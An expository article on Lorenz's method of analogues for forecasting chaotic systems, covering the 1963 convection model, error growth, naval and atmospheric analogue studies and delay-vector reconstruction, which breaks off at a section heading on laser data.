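# Lorenz's method of analogues: forecasting from similar past states, and where it fails

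## Similar states, attractors and the growth of small differences

In the method of analogues, a forecaster searches a record of a system's past behavior for a moment that closely resembles the present one, and predicts that what followed then will follow now. The past moment is called the *analogue*, the record is the *library*, and the state that came after the analogue is its *successor*. The method needs no equations, so people have tried it on weather, epidemics, animal populations and national economies, where the governing laws are unknown or hard to solve. Weather forecasters worked this way informally long before Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the method its modern form in 1969.

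An analogue forecast can fail for four reasons: the record of past states may hold no close match to the present one, close states may separate quickly, the match may leave out variables that matter, or the system may have begun to behave in ways not found in the record. The concepts needed to tell these failures apart come from the study of dynamical systems, and a small model of convection that Lorenz published in 1963 illustrates nearly all of them.

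### A system with three variables

Take a layer of fluid between a warm plate below and a cold plate above. ICTP's *Predictability Basics*, a set of lecture notes from the theoretical physics centre in Trieste, gives the physical picture. While the temperature difference is small, the fluid stays still and heat passes through it by conduction. With a larger difference warm fluid rises, loses its heat at the top and sinks again in steady rolls, and with a larger one still the rolls themselves start to vary in time. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, cut the equations for this flow down to three:

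dX/dt = 10(Y − X)

dY/dt = 28X − Y − XZ

dZ/dt = XY − (8/3)Z

X measures how vigorously the fluid circulates, and its sign gives the direction. Y is the temperature difference between the rising and the sinking fluid. Z measures how far the change of temperature with height departs from a straight line. The constants 10, 28 and 8/3 stand for the type of fluid, the strength of the heating and the shape of the rolls, and time is in the model's own units.

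The three numbers X, Y and Z at one moment are the *state* of the system. Plotted on three axes, the state is a point in *state space* (Lorenz wrote "phase space"). As time passes, the point moves along a path called a *trajectory*. The law of motion is *deterministic*, meaning that the present state fixes the whole future. Only one trajectory passes through each point, so a system that returned exactly to an earlier state would repeat itself forever. Lorenz's system did not repeat itself, but it came close to earlier states again and again, and the method of analogues uses these near returns.

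Lorenz computed the solution in steps of 0.01 time units. Starting close to rest, the point soon began to spiral around one of two steady patterns of convection (X = Y = −8.5, Z = 27), and the spiral widened slowly until about step 1650. The point then crossed to the other pattern (X = Y = 8.5), circled it once, crossed back, and kept switching at irregular intervals. One circuit takes about 0.7 time units.

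Trajectories that Lorenz started well away from this two-winged surface soon joined it, because the equations shrink any small block of state space to 0.00007 of its original volume in one circuit. The block can flatten into a thin sheet rather than shrink to a point. The set to which the motion settles, and in which it then stays, is the *attractor*. Lorenz had only numerical evidence and wrote that his conclusions were not mathematically proven. The mathematician Warwick Tucker later gave a computer-aided proof that the attractor exists, according to *Strong Fast Invertibility and Lyapunov Exponents for Linear Systems* (2021).

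Neighbouring states on the attractor move apart. Magri, Novoa and Özalp (2026) show this in *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data* by starting the system twice, with X at 20.0 and then at 20.1 and the other variables unchanged. Motion that follows a fixed law, but in which tiny differences grow exponentially on average, is called *chaos*, though Lorenz did not use the word in 1963 (Science News, *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years*). The average rate of growth is the *Lyapunov exponent*, λ. Sprott (2005), in *Lyapunov Exponent Spectrum Software*, calculated it as 0.906 per time unit for this system, and other calculations agree closely.

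### The recipe

The record is a series of states x(1), x(2), …, x(M), taken at equal intervals, where x(M) is the present state. In *The prediction of future from the past*, Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues (2012) describe the simplest version of the method. It finds the earlier state x(k) nearest to x(M) and uses the known x(k+T) as the forecast of the unknown x(M+T).

The search must exclude states from just before the present. The nearest neighbour of x(M) is often x(M−1), because the system has not had time to move far. The successor of x(M−1) is x(M), so the method would forecast no change.

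Under a deterministic law, the same state always leads to the same later states. The method of analogues also requires similar states to lead to similar later states, at least for a while. Cecconi and colleagues quote the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who thought the first principle was of little use because the same circumstances never recur. He also described a looser principle, that "from like antecedents follow like consequents".

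The results that Lorenz printed in 1963 are enough to try the recipe out. One of his tables lists the state, to a tenth of a unit, each time Z reached a peak. Treat step 5192 as the present, when the state was (11.9, 7.5, 35.8). The nearest of the earlier peaks is at step 2569, with the state (11.9, 7.6, 35.7). The peaks that followed step 2569 are then the forecast for those that followed step 5192:

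| Peak | Time since the match | Forecast Z | Actual Z | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 0 | 35.7 | 35.8 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 37.1 | 37.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 39.5 | 39.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 40.2 | 39.9 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 38.8 | 39.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 42.6 | 40.5 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 4.6 | 35.2 | 38.4 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 5.6 | 36.5 | 44.3 | 7.8 |
| 8 | 6.2 | 38.3 | 33.2 | 5.1 |

The forecast is very good for four peaks. It stays on the correct wing of the attractor through peak 7, including four switches between wings, although by then its value of Z is badly off. At peak 8 the two trajectories are on opposite wings.

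When the library holds several good analogues, the forecaster can combine them. *Using local dynamics to explain analog forecasting of chaotic systems* (Platzer, Yiou and colleagues, 2020) analyses three ways of doing so, usually with more weight on the closer analogues. The locally constant forecast is the weighted average of the successors. The locally incremental forecast adds the weighted average of the changes, x(k+T) − x(k), to the present state, which helps at short range because the forecast then starts from the right place. The locally linear forecast fits a linear regression from the analogues to their successors and applies it to the present state, so it can correct for analogues that all lie to one side of it.

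The forecaster must also choose whether to follow the analogues all the way to time T or to take one step and search the library again from the predicted state. Researchers still compare newer methods against the stepwise version. *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* (2026) compares its method with a single nearest neighbour, averages of three neighbours and a local linear fit on 54 systems, with 2,000 stored states each.

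### How long a match stays useful

Let d be the distance between the present state and its analogue. In a chaotic system a small distance grows, on average, by the same proportion in every unit of time, so after a time T it has become d·exp(λT). Let D be the largest error the forecaster can accept. Setting d·exp(λT) equal to D and solving for T gives the useful range of the forecast:

T = (1/λ)·ln(D/d)

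A tolerance of D = 1 is strict for a system where Z mostly peaks between 30 and 45. With that tolerance and λ = 0.906, a match at distance 0.1 keeps the forecast within tolerance for 2.5 time units, one at 0.01 for 5.1, and one at 0.001 for 7.6. Each tenfold improvement in the match adds 2.5 units, or about three and a half circuits. The *doubling time* of a small error, ln 2 divided by λ, is 0.77 units, or roughly one circuit.

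The pair of states from Lorenz's table fits the formula fairly well. Their printed distance is 0.14, so the formula gives an error of 2 after 2.9 time units, and the gap in Z passed 2 between 3.0 and 3.8. Rounding in the printed values alone could explain the difference. Also, λ is an average, and states separate faster in some parts of the attractor than in others.

Schötz and Boers (2025), in *Machine-Precision Prediction of Low-Dimensional Chaotic Systems from Noise-Free Data*, provide a far more extreme check of the formula, using fitted polynomials instead of analogues. The best earlier forecasts of the 1963 system from data had lasted about 13 Lyapunov times (one Lyapunov time is 1/λ, or 1.1 time units). Schötz and Boers made the early error about a billion times smaller, and their forecasts lasted 36 Lyapunov times. The natural logarithm of a billion is 20.7, so the formula gives a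 gain of about 21 Lyapunov times, close to the actual gain of 23.

The formula holds only while both d and D are small, because an error cannot grow larger than the attractor. Once the error is about as wide as the attractor, the forecast is no better than a state picked at random from the record. The formula also assumes that the analogue and the present state obey the same law. Platzer and colleagues relaxed this assumption by drawing their analogues from a version of the 1963 system with the constant 10 changed to 9. To a first approximation, the error of each successor is then the sum of two parts. The first is the initial mismatch, which the dynamics amplify and a closer match reduces. The second comes from the change in the law and is the same for every analogue, however close, so a longer library of the old behaviour does not reduce it.

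### Whether a close match exists

Whether the library contains a match depends on the *dimension* of the attractor. The chance of finding a past state within a small distance r of the present one falls in proportion to r raised to the dimension. Halving r would therefore halve the chance if the attractor were a line, cut it to a quarter if it were a surface, and cut it to an eighth if it were a solid. The dimension need not be a whole number. Platzer, Yiou and colleagues (2021), in *Probability distributions for analog-to-target distances*, give about 2.06 for the 1963 system, only slightly above the 2 of a surface.

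By this rule, a match ten times closer is about 115 times rarer, and it extends the forecast by the same 2.5 time units. Measured waits grow somewhat more slowly. Popovich (2026), in *Contraction versus Recurrence*, sampled the 1963 system every 0.02 time units and looked for matches on short strings of X values alone. The average wait was 222 steps for a match within 0.20 standard deviations, 607 for 0.10 and 1,636 for 0.05. Each halving of the distance multiplied the wait by about 2.7, whereas a dimension of 2.06 implies a factor of 4.2. Popovich attributes such shortfalls to the finite length of the runs and the sampling interval. At either rate, the wait is manageable with three variables. If the dimension were 20, a match ten times closer would be 10²⁰ times rarer.

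Dimension also affects how many analogues are worth combining. Adding analogues steadies the average, but each one added is a worse match. By the formula of Platzer and colleagues, the fortieth-best analogue in the 1963 system lies nearly seven times as far from the current state as the best one, which is a reason to use only a few. In a system of dimension 20, it would lie only about a quarter farther away than the best one, so using many would do little harm.

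The rarity of a match doesn't depend on the Lyapunov exponent, and the formula for T doesn't include the dimension. Good analogues can therefore be rare even in a system that isn't chaotic. Cecconi and colleagues give the example of a chain of many oscillators whose frequencies share no common multiple. Its motion is regular, but it takes an extremely long time to return near an earlier state. The 1963 system, by contrast, is chaotic but has many analogues.

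Even there, the plain analogue method forecasts only modestly well. *Machine Learning for Predicting Chaotic Systems* (Schötz, White and colleagues, 2024) tested it with a library of about 10,000 states and measured how long its error stayed below 0.4 standard deviations. With exact but irregularly spaced data, the average was 1.8 time units, against 7.1 for the best learned method. With noise added, the analogue average barely changed, at 1.7, while the best learned average fell to 2.3. On three variants of the system, copying the nearest state ranked between 37th and 41st of 51 methods when the data were exact and evenly spaced, and between first and sixth when they were noisy and irregular.

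At the end of his 1963 paper, Lorenz defined atmospheric analogues as states so alike that errors of observation could explain the differences. If two such states had occurred since observations began, he reasoned, the weather that followed them must at some point have differed, because the weather had not become periodic, and no forecasting scheme could have been right both times. He did not know whether they would take "a few days or a few centuries" to differ. In a model, one could find out by comparing runs from nearly identical starts. For the real atmosphere, Lorenz wrote that "we can wait for an analogue" if all other methods failed.

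## Forecasting from similar weather maps, and Lorenz's search of 1969

According to Cecconi and colleagues, weather forecasters worked mostly from experience until the First World War. A forecaster studied the boundaries between warm and cold air on the day's map, remembered earlier days that had looked much the same, and drew the next map accordingly. At the Meteorological Office in London, Ernest Gold's index of weather maps let forecasters look up similar days instead of remembering them.

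The English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson described this index at the start of his book *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process* (1922), then argued against it. Like Maxwell, he objected that the same circumstances never recur, and he used astronomy as an example. Astronomers predict the positions of the planets very accurately by calculating from the laws of motion. They don't look for an earlier night when everything in the sky stood in the same place, and there probably was no such night. Richardson proposed to forecast the weather in the same way, by solving the equations for the air's flow, heat and moisture.

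Both men were right, but a forecaster needs only a past map that stays close to the present weather for a day or so. Searching the records is the only way to find out whether they contain such maps and how long those maps stay close.

Richardson was also right that forecasting would come to rely on equations, though this took nearly thirty years. The first moderately successful 24-hour forecast from equations came in 1950 and needed a computer, as Lorenz (1982) recalls in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*. To predict more than a few days ahead, some forecasters kept using past weather for decades more.

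### The Navy's ten best maps

American forecasters sorted weather maps into types for military operations during the Second World War. In March 1969 the US Navy began using a computer to search for similar maps at its Fleet Numerical Weather Central in Monterey, California. McConathy and Thormeyer (1974) give an unusually frank account of the project in *Automated Long Range (Analog) Forecast Model*. The Navy wanted forecasts for 3 to 15 days ahead to protect ships in transit and plan operations. Its equation-based models had no skill beyond a few days, and large stretches of ocean lacked the observations needed to start them.

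The library held Northern Hemisphere maps back to 1946, at the surface and at the 500-millibar level. A 500-millibar map shows the altitude at which the air pressure falls to 500 millibars, typically around 5.5 kilometres. Winds at that level blow roughly along the map's contours, so the heights alone show where the jet stream runs and where its ridges and troughs lie.

At first the computer picked the single best match. The large-scale features of the best map correlated with those of the current one at only 0.70 to 0.75 on average (1 is a perfect match), and rarely above 0.85. Forecasts from these matches were seldom better than the simplest alternatives, whatever method the Navy used to choose the matches.

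In July 1970 the Navy switched to an average of ten maps. The computer took every day in the library that fell within 30 days of the current calendar date, about 1,680 days, and compared each with the present at some 1,500 points north of latitude 20. It kept the 40 best matches, threw out those whose previous ten days differed too much from the ten days before the present, and averaged the best ten of the rest. For a five-day forecast, it averaged the maps from five days after each of those ten analogues.

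The average of the ten maps always matched the present better than any one of them did, usually by 0.10 to 0.20 in correlation. A single analogue nearly always has highs and lows in the wrong place somewhere in the hemisphere, and averaging blurs these mistakes. The check on the previous ten days added little or nothing.

The Navy compared the forecasts with two baselines. *Persistence* repeats today's map for every day ahead, and *climatology* uses the average map for the month. The table shows the share of forecasts in which the ten-map average beat each baseline, for 192 forecasts up to November 1972 and 164 after it.

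| Days ahead | Beat persistence, 1970–72 | Beat persistence, 1972–74 | Beat climatology, 1970–72 | Beat climatology, 1972–74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 75% | 84% | 81% | 97% |
| 6–10 | 91% | 93% | 29% | 51% |
| 11–15 | 90% | 93% | 19% | 29% |

After the first two days, climatology is a much better benchmark for analogue forecasts than persistence. In the second week, the analogue forecasts were mostly less accurate than climatology. For day 12, the average map for the month would have been a better forecast.

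The scores improved after November 1972, although the library had barely grown, because the Navy began using a later, more complete set of observations for the present map, taken at the same hour as the climatological maps. From then on, the analogue forecasts stayed better than climatology for about eight days, and for somewhat less in autumn.

The average of ten maps from the same season looks more like the seasonal norm than any single map does. As a result, the forecast highs and lows were 10 to 30 percent too weak, and the forecasts captured only about half of the actual change. Some of the improvement over the single analogue probably came from this averaging toward the norm, since a forecast that stays near the norm avoids large errors.

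A small test on local rainfall fits the same pattern. From December 1971 to March 1972, the Navy issued 34 two-week forecasts of whether it would rain in Monterey on each day. Climatology was right on 60.9 percent of days. In the first week, analogues chosen for the whole hemisphere got 61.7 percent, and analogues chosen for the region got 67.7 percent. In the second week they got 54.2 and 56.2 percent, both worse than climatology. (Later forecasters made much more of matching over small regions.)

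McConathy and Thormeyer also admitted that they could not tell in advance which ten analogues would turn out best, so a closer match on the day did not reliably mean a better forecast. They saw the system as a stopgap until better computers and satellite observations allowed forecasts from the equations to replace it.

### Using analogues to measure error growth

Cecconi and colleagues note that Lorenz firmly agreed with Richardson that forecasters should solve the equations. He expected analogue forecasts of the atmosphere to fail for lack of good matches. He wanted analogues to measure how fast small errors grow in the real atmosphere.

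Until then, researchers had measured error growth only in models, by comparing runs from slightly different starts. Lorenz (1965) was the first to do this systematically, in *A study of the predictability of a 28-variable atmospheric model*. He found that the growth rate depended strongly on the current weather pattern, and that small errors doubled in about four days on the long-term average. A 1966 report by a panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated a doubling time of five days after tests with larger models. In 1969 Joseph Smagorinsky got three days from a nine-level model that included moisture, which earlier models had left out.

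The estimates therefore depended on the model and tended to shrink as the models improved. Some meteorologists suspected that such experiments revealed more about the models than about the atmosphere. Dockery (1972) describes this worry in *An Analytic Study of the Predictability of the Flow in a Dish-Pan*, a master's thesis that Lorenz supervised at MIT.

Analogues offered a way to measure error growth without knowing the correct equations. If two observed states of the atmosphere are nearly alike, one can treat the second as the first plus a small error. The records contain what happened after each of them, so the difference between the two sequences shows how the error grew. The two sequences are in effect a twin experiment run with the correct equations.

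Lorenz searched for similar weather maps in *Atmospheric predictability as revealed by naturally occurring analogues* (1969). He used twice-daily heights of the 200-, 500- and 850-millibar surfaces, which lie roughly 12, 5.5 and 1.5 kilometres up, at 1,003 points over the Northern Hemisphere from 1963 through 1967. To measure the distance between two states, he squared the difference in height at every point on each surface, took a weighted average over the points and surfaces, and then took the square root.

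Lorenz compared only states from different years that fell within one month of the same calendar date. Using different years excluded maps from just before or after the one being matched, as the basic method requires. He set the one-month limit because the sun heats the hemisphere so differently in January and July that a winter map and a summer map would develop differently even if they looked alike.

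According to Dockery, Lorenz thought that true analogues should agree not only in heights but also in wind, temperature, water vapour, cloud, sea surface temperature and extent of snow. He used heights for convenience. On the scale of his grid, wind and temperature follow closely from the heights, but moisture, sea temperature and snow do not. Two states that looked alike to him could therefore still have been false neighbours, with similar heights but differences in these other variables.

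Among more than 400,000 pairs of weather maps that met his conditions, Lorenz found "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones". The closest pair differed by more than half as much as an average pair, and he estimated that finding one that differed by only half as much would take 140 years of records. The differences within the closest pairs then grew by nearly ten percent a day, a rate at which an error doubles in about eight days.

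Lorenz did not take the eight-day figure at face value. It was far longer than any of the better models had suggested, which would have been good news for forecasters, but he had too few close matches to measure how quickly close states separate. Two maps that already differ by well over half of the largest difference normally seen have little room to grow further apart.

### The quadratic hypothesis

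To get from mediocre analogues to truly small errors, Lorenz needed a rule for how the growth rate changes with the size of the error. Let E be the error at time t. While E is small, it should grow in proportion to itself, at some rate a. As E approaches the difference between two randomly chosen maps, the growth has to stop. Lorenz assumed that a term in E² does the stopping:

dE/dt = aE − bE²

If one measures E as a fraction of its final value, so that it levels off at 1, then b equals a and the equation becomes

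dE/dt = aE(1 − E)

Its solution is an S-shaped curve:

E/(1 − E) = exp[a(t − t₀)]

where t₀ is the time at which the error reaches half its final value.

The proportional growth rate is then a(1 − E). For a tiny error this is simply a, and the doubling time is (ln 2)/a. For an error that has already covered a fraction E of the distance to its final value, growth is slower by the factor 1 − E, so the doubling time looks longer than it really is. Correcting for this takes one multiplication:

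true doubling time = apparent doubling time × (1 − E)

Lorenz found an apparent doubling time of about 8 days, from which he extrapolated an estimate of about 2.5 days for very small errors. The two figures are consistent if the difference between the closest pairs was about 0.69 of its final value, because 8 × (1 − 0.69) is about 2.5.

How much can one trust a correction that large? It depends on how far out the closest pairs were, and also on the assumed shape of the curve. Suppose that the equation held for the square of the error rather than for the error itself, which is no less natural an assumption, since researchers often work with squared errors. The correction factor would then be 1 − E² instead of 1 − E. Here is what an apparent doubling time of 8 days becomes under each version:

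| Closest pairs, as a fraction of the final error | Equation applied to the error | Equation applied to the squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3.2 days | 5.1 days |
| 0.69 | 2.5 days | 4.2 days |
| 0.75 | 2.0 days | 3.5 days |

The observations alone are therefore compatible with anything from about two to five days, roughly the range the models had already produced. Lorenz later called the results of the assumption reasonable but not easy to verify. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, a 2024 review of his work from the 1960s, states that the record was too short to contain close analogues and that the hypothesis made up for their absence.

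The search firmly established only that two states of the real atmosphere, with every cloud and gust included, move apart, and that mediocre pairs do so slowly. The 2.5-day figure depends on the equation.

### A tank of water and a forecast model

One way to test the result is to use a fluid that behaves like the atmosphere but is easier to watch for a long time. Dockery used a dish-pan, a cylinder of water on a turntable, heated at the rim and cooled at the centre. At the right speed and temperature difference, a jet forms around the axis and develops waves that never quite repeat, much like the jet stream around the pole. The equations for the tank have the same form as those for the atmosphere, and real water includes motions too small for any computer model. The tank also has no seasons, but it has no clouds or mountains either, and Dockery could see only the flow at the surface.

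Dockery measured velocities from the streaks that tracers on the water left in about 100 photographs. These give at most 4,950 pairs, about a hundredth as many as Lorenz had. Because the tank is the same in every direction, Dockery hoped to get more matches by rotating one photograph against another, but this produced no more good matches. Like Lorenz, he found plenty of mediocre analogues and no close ones.

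Dockery's closest pairs had a doubling time of 6.6 "days", where a day is one turn of the tank, and the quadratic hypothesis reduced this to 1.7. Dockery reported that 1.7 is not statistically different from Lorenz's 2.5. This is some evidence that Lorenz's result was not an accident of the five years he used. It does little to support the hypothesis, because Dockery used the same equation to make an even larger correction, and with so few photographs a rather different answer might also have counted as "not statistically different".

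A much better test became possible once forecast models ran every day. In his 1982 study, Lorenz used the archives of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts for 100 days from December 1980 to March 1981. For each day, the centre had both an analysis, which is its best estimate of the state of the weather, and a forecast made a day earlier. The two differed by 25 metres on average in the height of the 500-millibar surface. They were therefore very good analogues, and the centre had already run its model forward from both.

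The 25-metre difference took about 3.5 days to double. Larger differences grew more slowly and levelled off at around 110 metres. The starting difference was thus 23 percent of the final value, whereas the closest real pairs in Lorenz's 1969 search had started at well over half. When Lorenz plotted the growth of the difference against its size, the points fell close to the parabola that the quadratic hypothesis requires. The best-fitting curve gave a doubling time of 2.4 days for very small errors.

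With a doubling time of 2.4 days and a final value of 110 metres, the equation implies that a difference of 25 metres should grow to 50 metres in 3.6 days, almost exactly what Lorenz observed. The extrapolation was also much smaller this time, from 3.5 days to 2.4.

This is good evidence for the equation, but the 1982 experiment measured how quickly two runs of the same model separate, and Lorenz had used analogues to avoid relying on that kind of evidence. The agreement with the 1969 study is still useful because that study used the real atmosphere. Its analogues were poor matches, but the model runs were close ones and did not share that weakness.

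The archives also contained the errors of the actual forecasts, which grew about twice as fast as the differences between runs. The errors grew faster because the model did not follow quite the same laws as the atmosphere.

### Where the two-week limit came from

*Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates* (2024) traces the well-known limit of about two weeks on weather prediction to the Mintz–Arakawa model, an early simulation of the global atmosphere developed at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which errors doubled in five days. Charney's panel relied mainly on this model in 1966, when it put the limit at "about two weeks in the winter and somewhat longer in the summer". People often credit the figure to Lorenz's papers of 1969 instead.

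The panel's other models did not all give the same result. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* describes an early model of Smagorinsky's in which the simulated flow was almost periodic for the first 30 days and small errors barely grew. The flow then became irregular, and errors started to double every six or seven days. The panel remarked that the near-periodic phase did not look much like the real atmosphere, which always seems to be strongly unstable.

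In 1969 Lorenz estimated that weather could be predicted "perhaps three weeks" ahead, though he was reluctant to name a maximum. This estimate came from a separate calculation of how errors spread from small motions to large ones, and the analogue study contributed only the rate at which errors grow.

The range of a forecast also depends on the initial error and on the largest error one will accept. By the quadratic equation and the 1982 figures, an error of 25 metres reaches 90 percent of its final value after 12 days, 95 percent after 14, and 99 percent after 20. The range could therefore fairly be described as two weeks or three, depending on the error one accepts.

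Lorenz thought better observations would extend forecasts by less than the error doubling time implied. With errors doubling about every three days, each halving of the initial error should add three days of useful forecast, but the models left out the uncertainty in small features such as thunderstorms. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, argued that errors in the smallest motions reach their full size within a fraction of a day. After about a day they would cause errors of around one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind at larger scales, even if those scales had been known perfectly at the start. These larger-scale errors would then double every three days. He concluded that forecasts of day-to-day weather have an absolute limit of "a few weeks".

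That argument is about the weather as a whole, but large patterns may last longer than small ones. Liddle, Moosmüller and Lewis (2023) returned to real analogues to test this in *System Predictability Assessed by Low Wavenumber Fourier Components and Analogue Pair Progression*. They were interested in the large ridges of high pressure that sometimes sit over the eastern Pacific and the western United States in winter, keeping storms away from the mountains and contributing to drought.

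They searched 38 winters, from 1979 to 2016, using the same three pressure surfaces as Lorenz. Their data came from a *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. The closest pair differed by 72.7 metres, which is 47 percent of the 155.2-metre difference between pairs that had lost all resemblance. This match was only modestly better than Lorenz's best.

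Liddle and colleagues reasoned that many fairly good pairs of maps would give a steadier picture than a few excellent ones, so they used all 22,287 pairs that differed by less than 100 metres. They split the 500-millibar heights around the globe into waves, numbered by how many ridges each has around a full circle of latitude. Waves 3 to 5 are closest in size to the Pacific ridges. For each wave, they tracked the average difference between the paired maps until it was as large as that between unrelated maps.

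For the largest waves, the pairs still resembled each other after the usual limit of 10 to 14 days. Some still did after 21 days, the longest period the method could measure.

The pairs were about as mediocre as those of 1969, but that matters less here because Liddle and colleagues wanted to know when a resemblance disappears, which they could observe directly. Lorenz had to extrapolate to estimate how fast very small errors grow. If anything, pairs that started closer together should have stayed alike for longer.

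The result is weakest at the far end of the curve, where the average difference flattens out as it approaches the level of unrelated maps, so a little noise can move the crossing by days. A stricter cutoff of 75 metres left few pairs, and the curve for the full maps was so ragged that the authors doubted their own reading of 20 days. They also acknowledged that the 100-metre cutoff was somewhat arbitrary. Their result makes it likely that the largest waves remain predictable beyond two weeks, but it does not show for how long.

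## Predicting chaotic records in the 1980s, and the claim that the climate is low-dimensional

Lorenz compared weather maps at about a thousand points on three pressure surfaces, and he still had to leave out moisture and sea temperature. Most forecasters have far less data. A health department may have only monthly counts of measles cases, and a physicist only the brightness of a laser. The method of analogues calls for complete states, which a single series of numbers does not seem to provide. Two months with the same number of measles cases can differ greatly in how many children could still catch the disease, and later months will then differ too, so a match on case counts alone could easily be a false neighbour.

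Around 1980 physicists and mathematicians found a way around this problem, using past values of the one measured variable in place of the unmeasured ones. With this technique, analogue forecasts began to work well on laboratory fluids and lasers. The technique also led several researchers to claim that the Earth's climate has only three or four effective dimensions. If they had been right, even a short climate record would have contained many good analogues.

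### One variable in place of several

The state of a swinging pendulum consists of two numbers, its position and its speed. Suppose someone records only the position, twelve times per swing:

0, 0.50, 0.87, 1.00, 0.87, 0.50, 0, −0.50, −0.87, −1.00, −0.87, −0.50, 0, …

If the present reading is 0.50, some matches in the record are followed by 0.87 and others by 0, because the pendulum passes the same position on its way out and on its way back. Including the previous reading separates the two cases, since the pair (0.50, 0) occurs on the way out and (0.50, 0.87) on the way back.

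A *delay vector* is a list of the current reading and some earlier ones. The forecaster treats each delay vector as a point in a new state space, with one axis for the current reading, one for the reading a fixed delay earlier, and so on, and then searches for analogues as before.

The same thing happens in Lorenz's 1963 system, where one can follow it in the equations. Popovich gives the state at one instant as X = 4.111, Y = 6.978, Z = 13.847 and supposes that an observer sees only X. Two readings of X close together give its rate of change, which is 28.67 at that instant. The first equation, dX/dt = 10(Y − X), then gives Y:

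Y = X + (dX/dt)/10 = 4.111 + 2.867 = 6.978

A third reading shows how fast the rate itself is changing, and from that the observer can work out dY/dt, which is 51.2. The second equation then gives Z:

Z = 28 − (Y + dY/dt)/X = 28 − 58.2/4.111 = 13.85

Three successive values of X therefore determine the whole state. An observer who doesn't know the equations can't calculate the state from them, but doesn't need to, because similar sets of readings come from similar states.

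In practice nobody takes the readings so close together, because small errors would hide the differences between them. An error of 0.1 in one of two readings 0.02 time units apart would change the inferred Y by 0.5. If the delay between readings is too long, chaos erases most of the connection between one reading and the next. Popovich used five readings of X spaced 0.16 time units apart, so each vector covers a little less than one circuit of the attractor. One of these vectors is (7.66, 4.07, 6.26, 12.20, 8.76), with the newest reading first.

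In 1980 Norman Packard and colleagues proposed reconstructing states this way, and in 1981 the mathematician Floris Takens proved a theorem that justifies it. If a delay vector has more than twice as many readings as the attractor has dimensions, then for nearly any measured variable it corresponds to exactly one state. The correspondence is smooth in both directions, so close vectors come from close states. The attractor of the 1963 system has a dimension of about 2.06, so five readings are enough. Fewer are often enough for forecasting. *Prediction in Projection* (2018) argues that forecasts from deliberately incomplete reconstructions can be as good as those from full ones.

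The 1963 system shows why the word "nearly" is needed. Changing the signs of both X and Y leaves its equations unchanged, so every trajectory has a mirror image on the opposite wing with the same values of Z. Someone who measured only Z could never tell which wing the system was on, however many past readings they used. The theorem also assumes exact readings from a system that follows a fixed law. The method "requires very complete determinism", according to lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University. If random shocks keep disturbing the system, past readings cannot fully determine the present state.

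### Laboratory fluids, measles and plankton

In *Predicting Chaotic Time Series*, Farmer and Sidorowich (1987) made forecasts by building delay vectors from a record, finding the neighbours of the present vector, and fitting a simple rule that related those neighbours to their successors. They applied the method to a simulated equation with a time lag and to laboratory measurements of two fluids, one in a layer heated from below, which Lorenz's three equations model in simplified form, and one between rotating cylinders.

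They also estimated how large the errors should be. On an attractor of dimension D, the distance to the nearest neighbour among N stored points shrinks like N^(−1/D). Copying the nearest neighbour gives an error proportional to that distance. A local linear fit accounts for the slope, so its error is proportional to the square of the distance, or N^(−2/D). With D = 2 and ten times as much clean data, the first error falls by a factor of 3.2 and the second by a factor of 10. Both factors shrink as D grows, and at D = 20 they are only 1.1 and 1.3.

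Theiler, Galdrikian and colleagues (1991), in *Testing for nonlinearity in time series*, reanalysed convection data that Farmer and Sidorowich had used, measured in a real fluid. They estimated a dimension of about 3.8 and found that local forecasts were far more accurate than forecasts of random data with the same average behaviour. The difference was about forty times the scatter expected by chance. Farmer and Sidorowich had also found that their method beat linear forecasts of these data by a wide margin.

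Convection in a laboratory cell is an easy case, because the experimenter controls the heating and can record for as long as necessary. In 1990 the ecologist George Sugihara and the theoretical biologist Robert May tried records from uncontrolled systems, namely monthly counts of measles and chickenpox cases in New York City and counts of diatoms, a kind of plankton, from a pier in California.

Their forecasts used only the few nearest neighbours needed to surround the present point, and gave closer ones more weight. They drew the library from the first half of each record and forecast the second half. Then they plotted the correlation between forecasts and outcomes against the number of steps ahead.

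Sugihara and May expected the shape of this plot to distinguish chaos from noise. In a chaotic system, neighbouring states drift apart, so forecasts start out good but get steadily worse. If the system instead repeats a regular cycle and the irregularity comes only from measurement errors, a forecast ten steps ahead should be about as good as a forecast one step ahead, because the errors degrade both equally.

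The measles forecasts lost skill as the lead time grew, which suggested chaos, while the chickenpox forecasts kept their skill, which fits a yearly cycle with noise on top. The plankton forecasts were less accurate even at short lead times and also got worse as the lead time grew, so Sugihara and May concluded that both chaos and noise were present.

Tsonis and Elsner (1992), in *Nonlinear prediction as a way of distinguishing chaos from random fractal sequences*, pointed out that this test only distinguishes chaos from noise whose successive values are unrelated. It can fail for the many random processes that have memory, because forecasts of those also lose skill with lead time. For example, tomorrow's value of a random walk will be close to today's, but next month's may be far from it.

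Tsonis and Elsner proposed distinguishing chaos from a random walk by how the error grows. It grows exponentially in chaos and like the square root of time in a random walk. If a chaotic error doubles every step, it grows eightfold between the first step and the fourth, while the random-walk error only doubles. The difference is easy to see in a long, clean record. In a few hundred months of case counts, even the best matches are not very close, so the error has little room to grow before it levels off, and the two curves would be much harder to tell apart.

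The measles result therefore remained open to dispute. According to Theiler and colleagues, the ecologist Stephen Ellner showed that several "plausible alternatives" to chaos could explain the measles and chickenpox data. The forecasts themselves were real, since Sugihara and May tested them on data outside the library. An analogue forecast of measles can be useful whether or not the epidemic is chaotic. (Later researchers went on to use the technique for epidemics and animal populations in their own right.)

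### A thousand readings from a laser

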